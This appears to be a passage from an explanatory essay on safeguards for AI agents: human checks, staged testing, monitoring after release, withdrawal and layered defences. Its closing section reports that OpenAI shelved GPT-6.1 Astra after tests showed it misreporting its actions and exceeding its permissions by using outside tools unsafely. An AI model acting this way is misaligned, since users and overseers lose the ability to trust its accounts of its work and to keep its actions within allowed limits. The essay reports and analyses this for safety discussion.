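*Distributional AGI Safety* goes further, proposing to keep markets of AI agents separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Information would enter through vetted channels, and a person would check payments, messages and programs before they took effect outside the market. Safety would then depend again on a human judge, who would be tired. A clerk who checks 400 actions in a working day has little more than a minute for each, and may see hundreds of harmless ones before a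 harmful one.

Tests before release are the best safeguard against rare failures, because testers can stage a rare situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up in one request in 10,000 and the service handles it badly one time in ten, which gives the accident rate in the earlier example, one in 100,000. Testers who stage the situation 100 times will see about ten failures, while developers who relied on ratings might need hundreds of thousands of ratings. Experts can stage situations that ordinary users wouldn't think of, and outside testers have less reason than the developer to want the service to pass. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that high-risk sectors may require agents to run in a closed environment before release.

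But testers must think of a situation before they can test for it, and someone must decide how many failures are too many. Hammond and colleagues also complain that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon be dealing with one another. The booking assistant would pass any test with one patient and one clinic. To find the problem, testers would have to simulate a town full of patients who all used the assistant, and it is hard to make such a simulation both realistic and affordable.

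Monitoring after release can detect slow harms and effects between services if someone measures the right thing. In this case, that is the number of unused appointments, which the clinic knows but the assistant's developer may not. If the number rises from 2 a week to 20, someone must still decide whether the assistant is to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a harmful order placed by an agent may have several causes, such as a misleading web page, the search that found it, the model that followed it, and the person who let the agent spend money. Without a record connecting these steps, a court could not divide liability among those responsible.

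The power to withdraw a service makes it possible to act on these findings. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Withdrawing a service is harder when other services depend on it. If the clinic has closed its phone line because nearly everyone books by assistant, switching the assistant off leaves patients with no way to book. The company that can withdraw a service usually earns money from it, which is an argument for giving regulators the power as well.

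*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends using many such defences together, in four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. No single measure is likely to be enough, and the combination is robust only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. If the same developer writes the rules, runs the tests and decides what to monitor, one mistaken assumption can make all three fail.

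### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

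Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing them. In some cases, though, it turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still having it push through obstacles.

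Users might well have preferred the new model, because they would have seen it finish more tasks. Their ratings would not have captured its two faults, which were in its actions outside the conversation and its inaccurate accounts of those actions. A user who believes a false account will rate the work as described rather than the work the model actually did.

People still made the final decision. Jain described safety as a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI sets for itself. The company was also under scrutiny after several incidents in which its models had gone beyond their limits during training and testing, so it is hard to know whether the same results would have stopped the release without that scrutiny. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety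 reasons.

OpenAI said it would investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not identify the evaluations, so readers could not judge how far the model fell short of the required standard.
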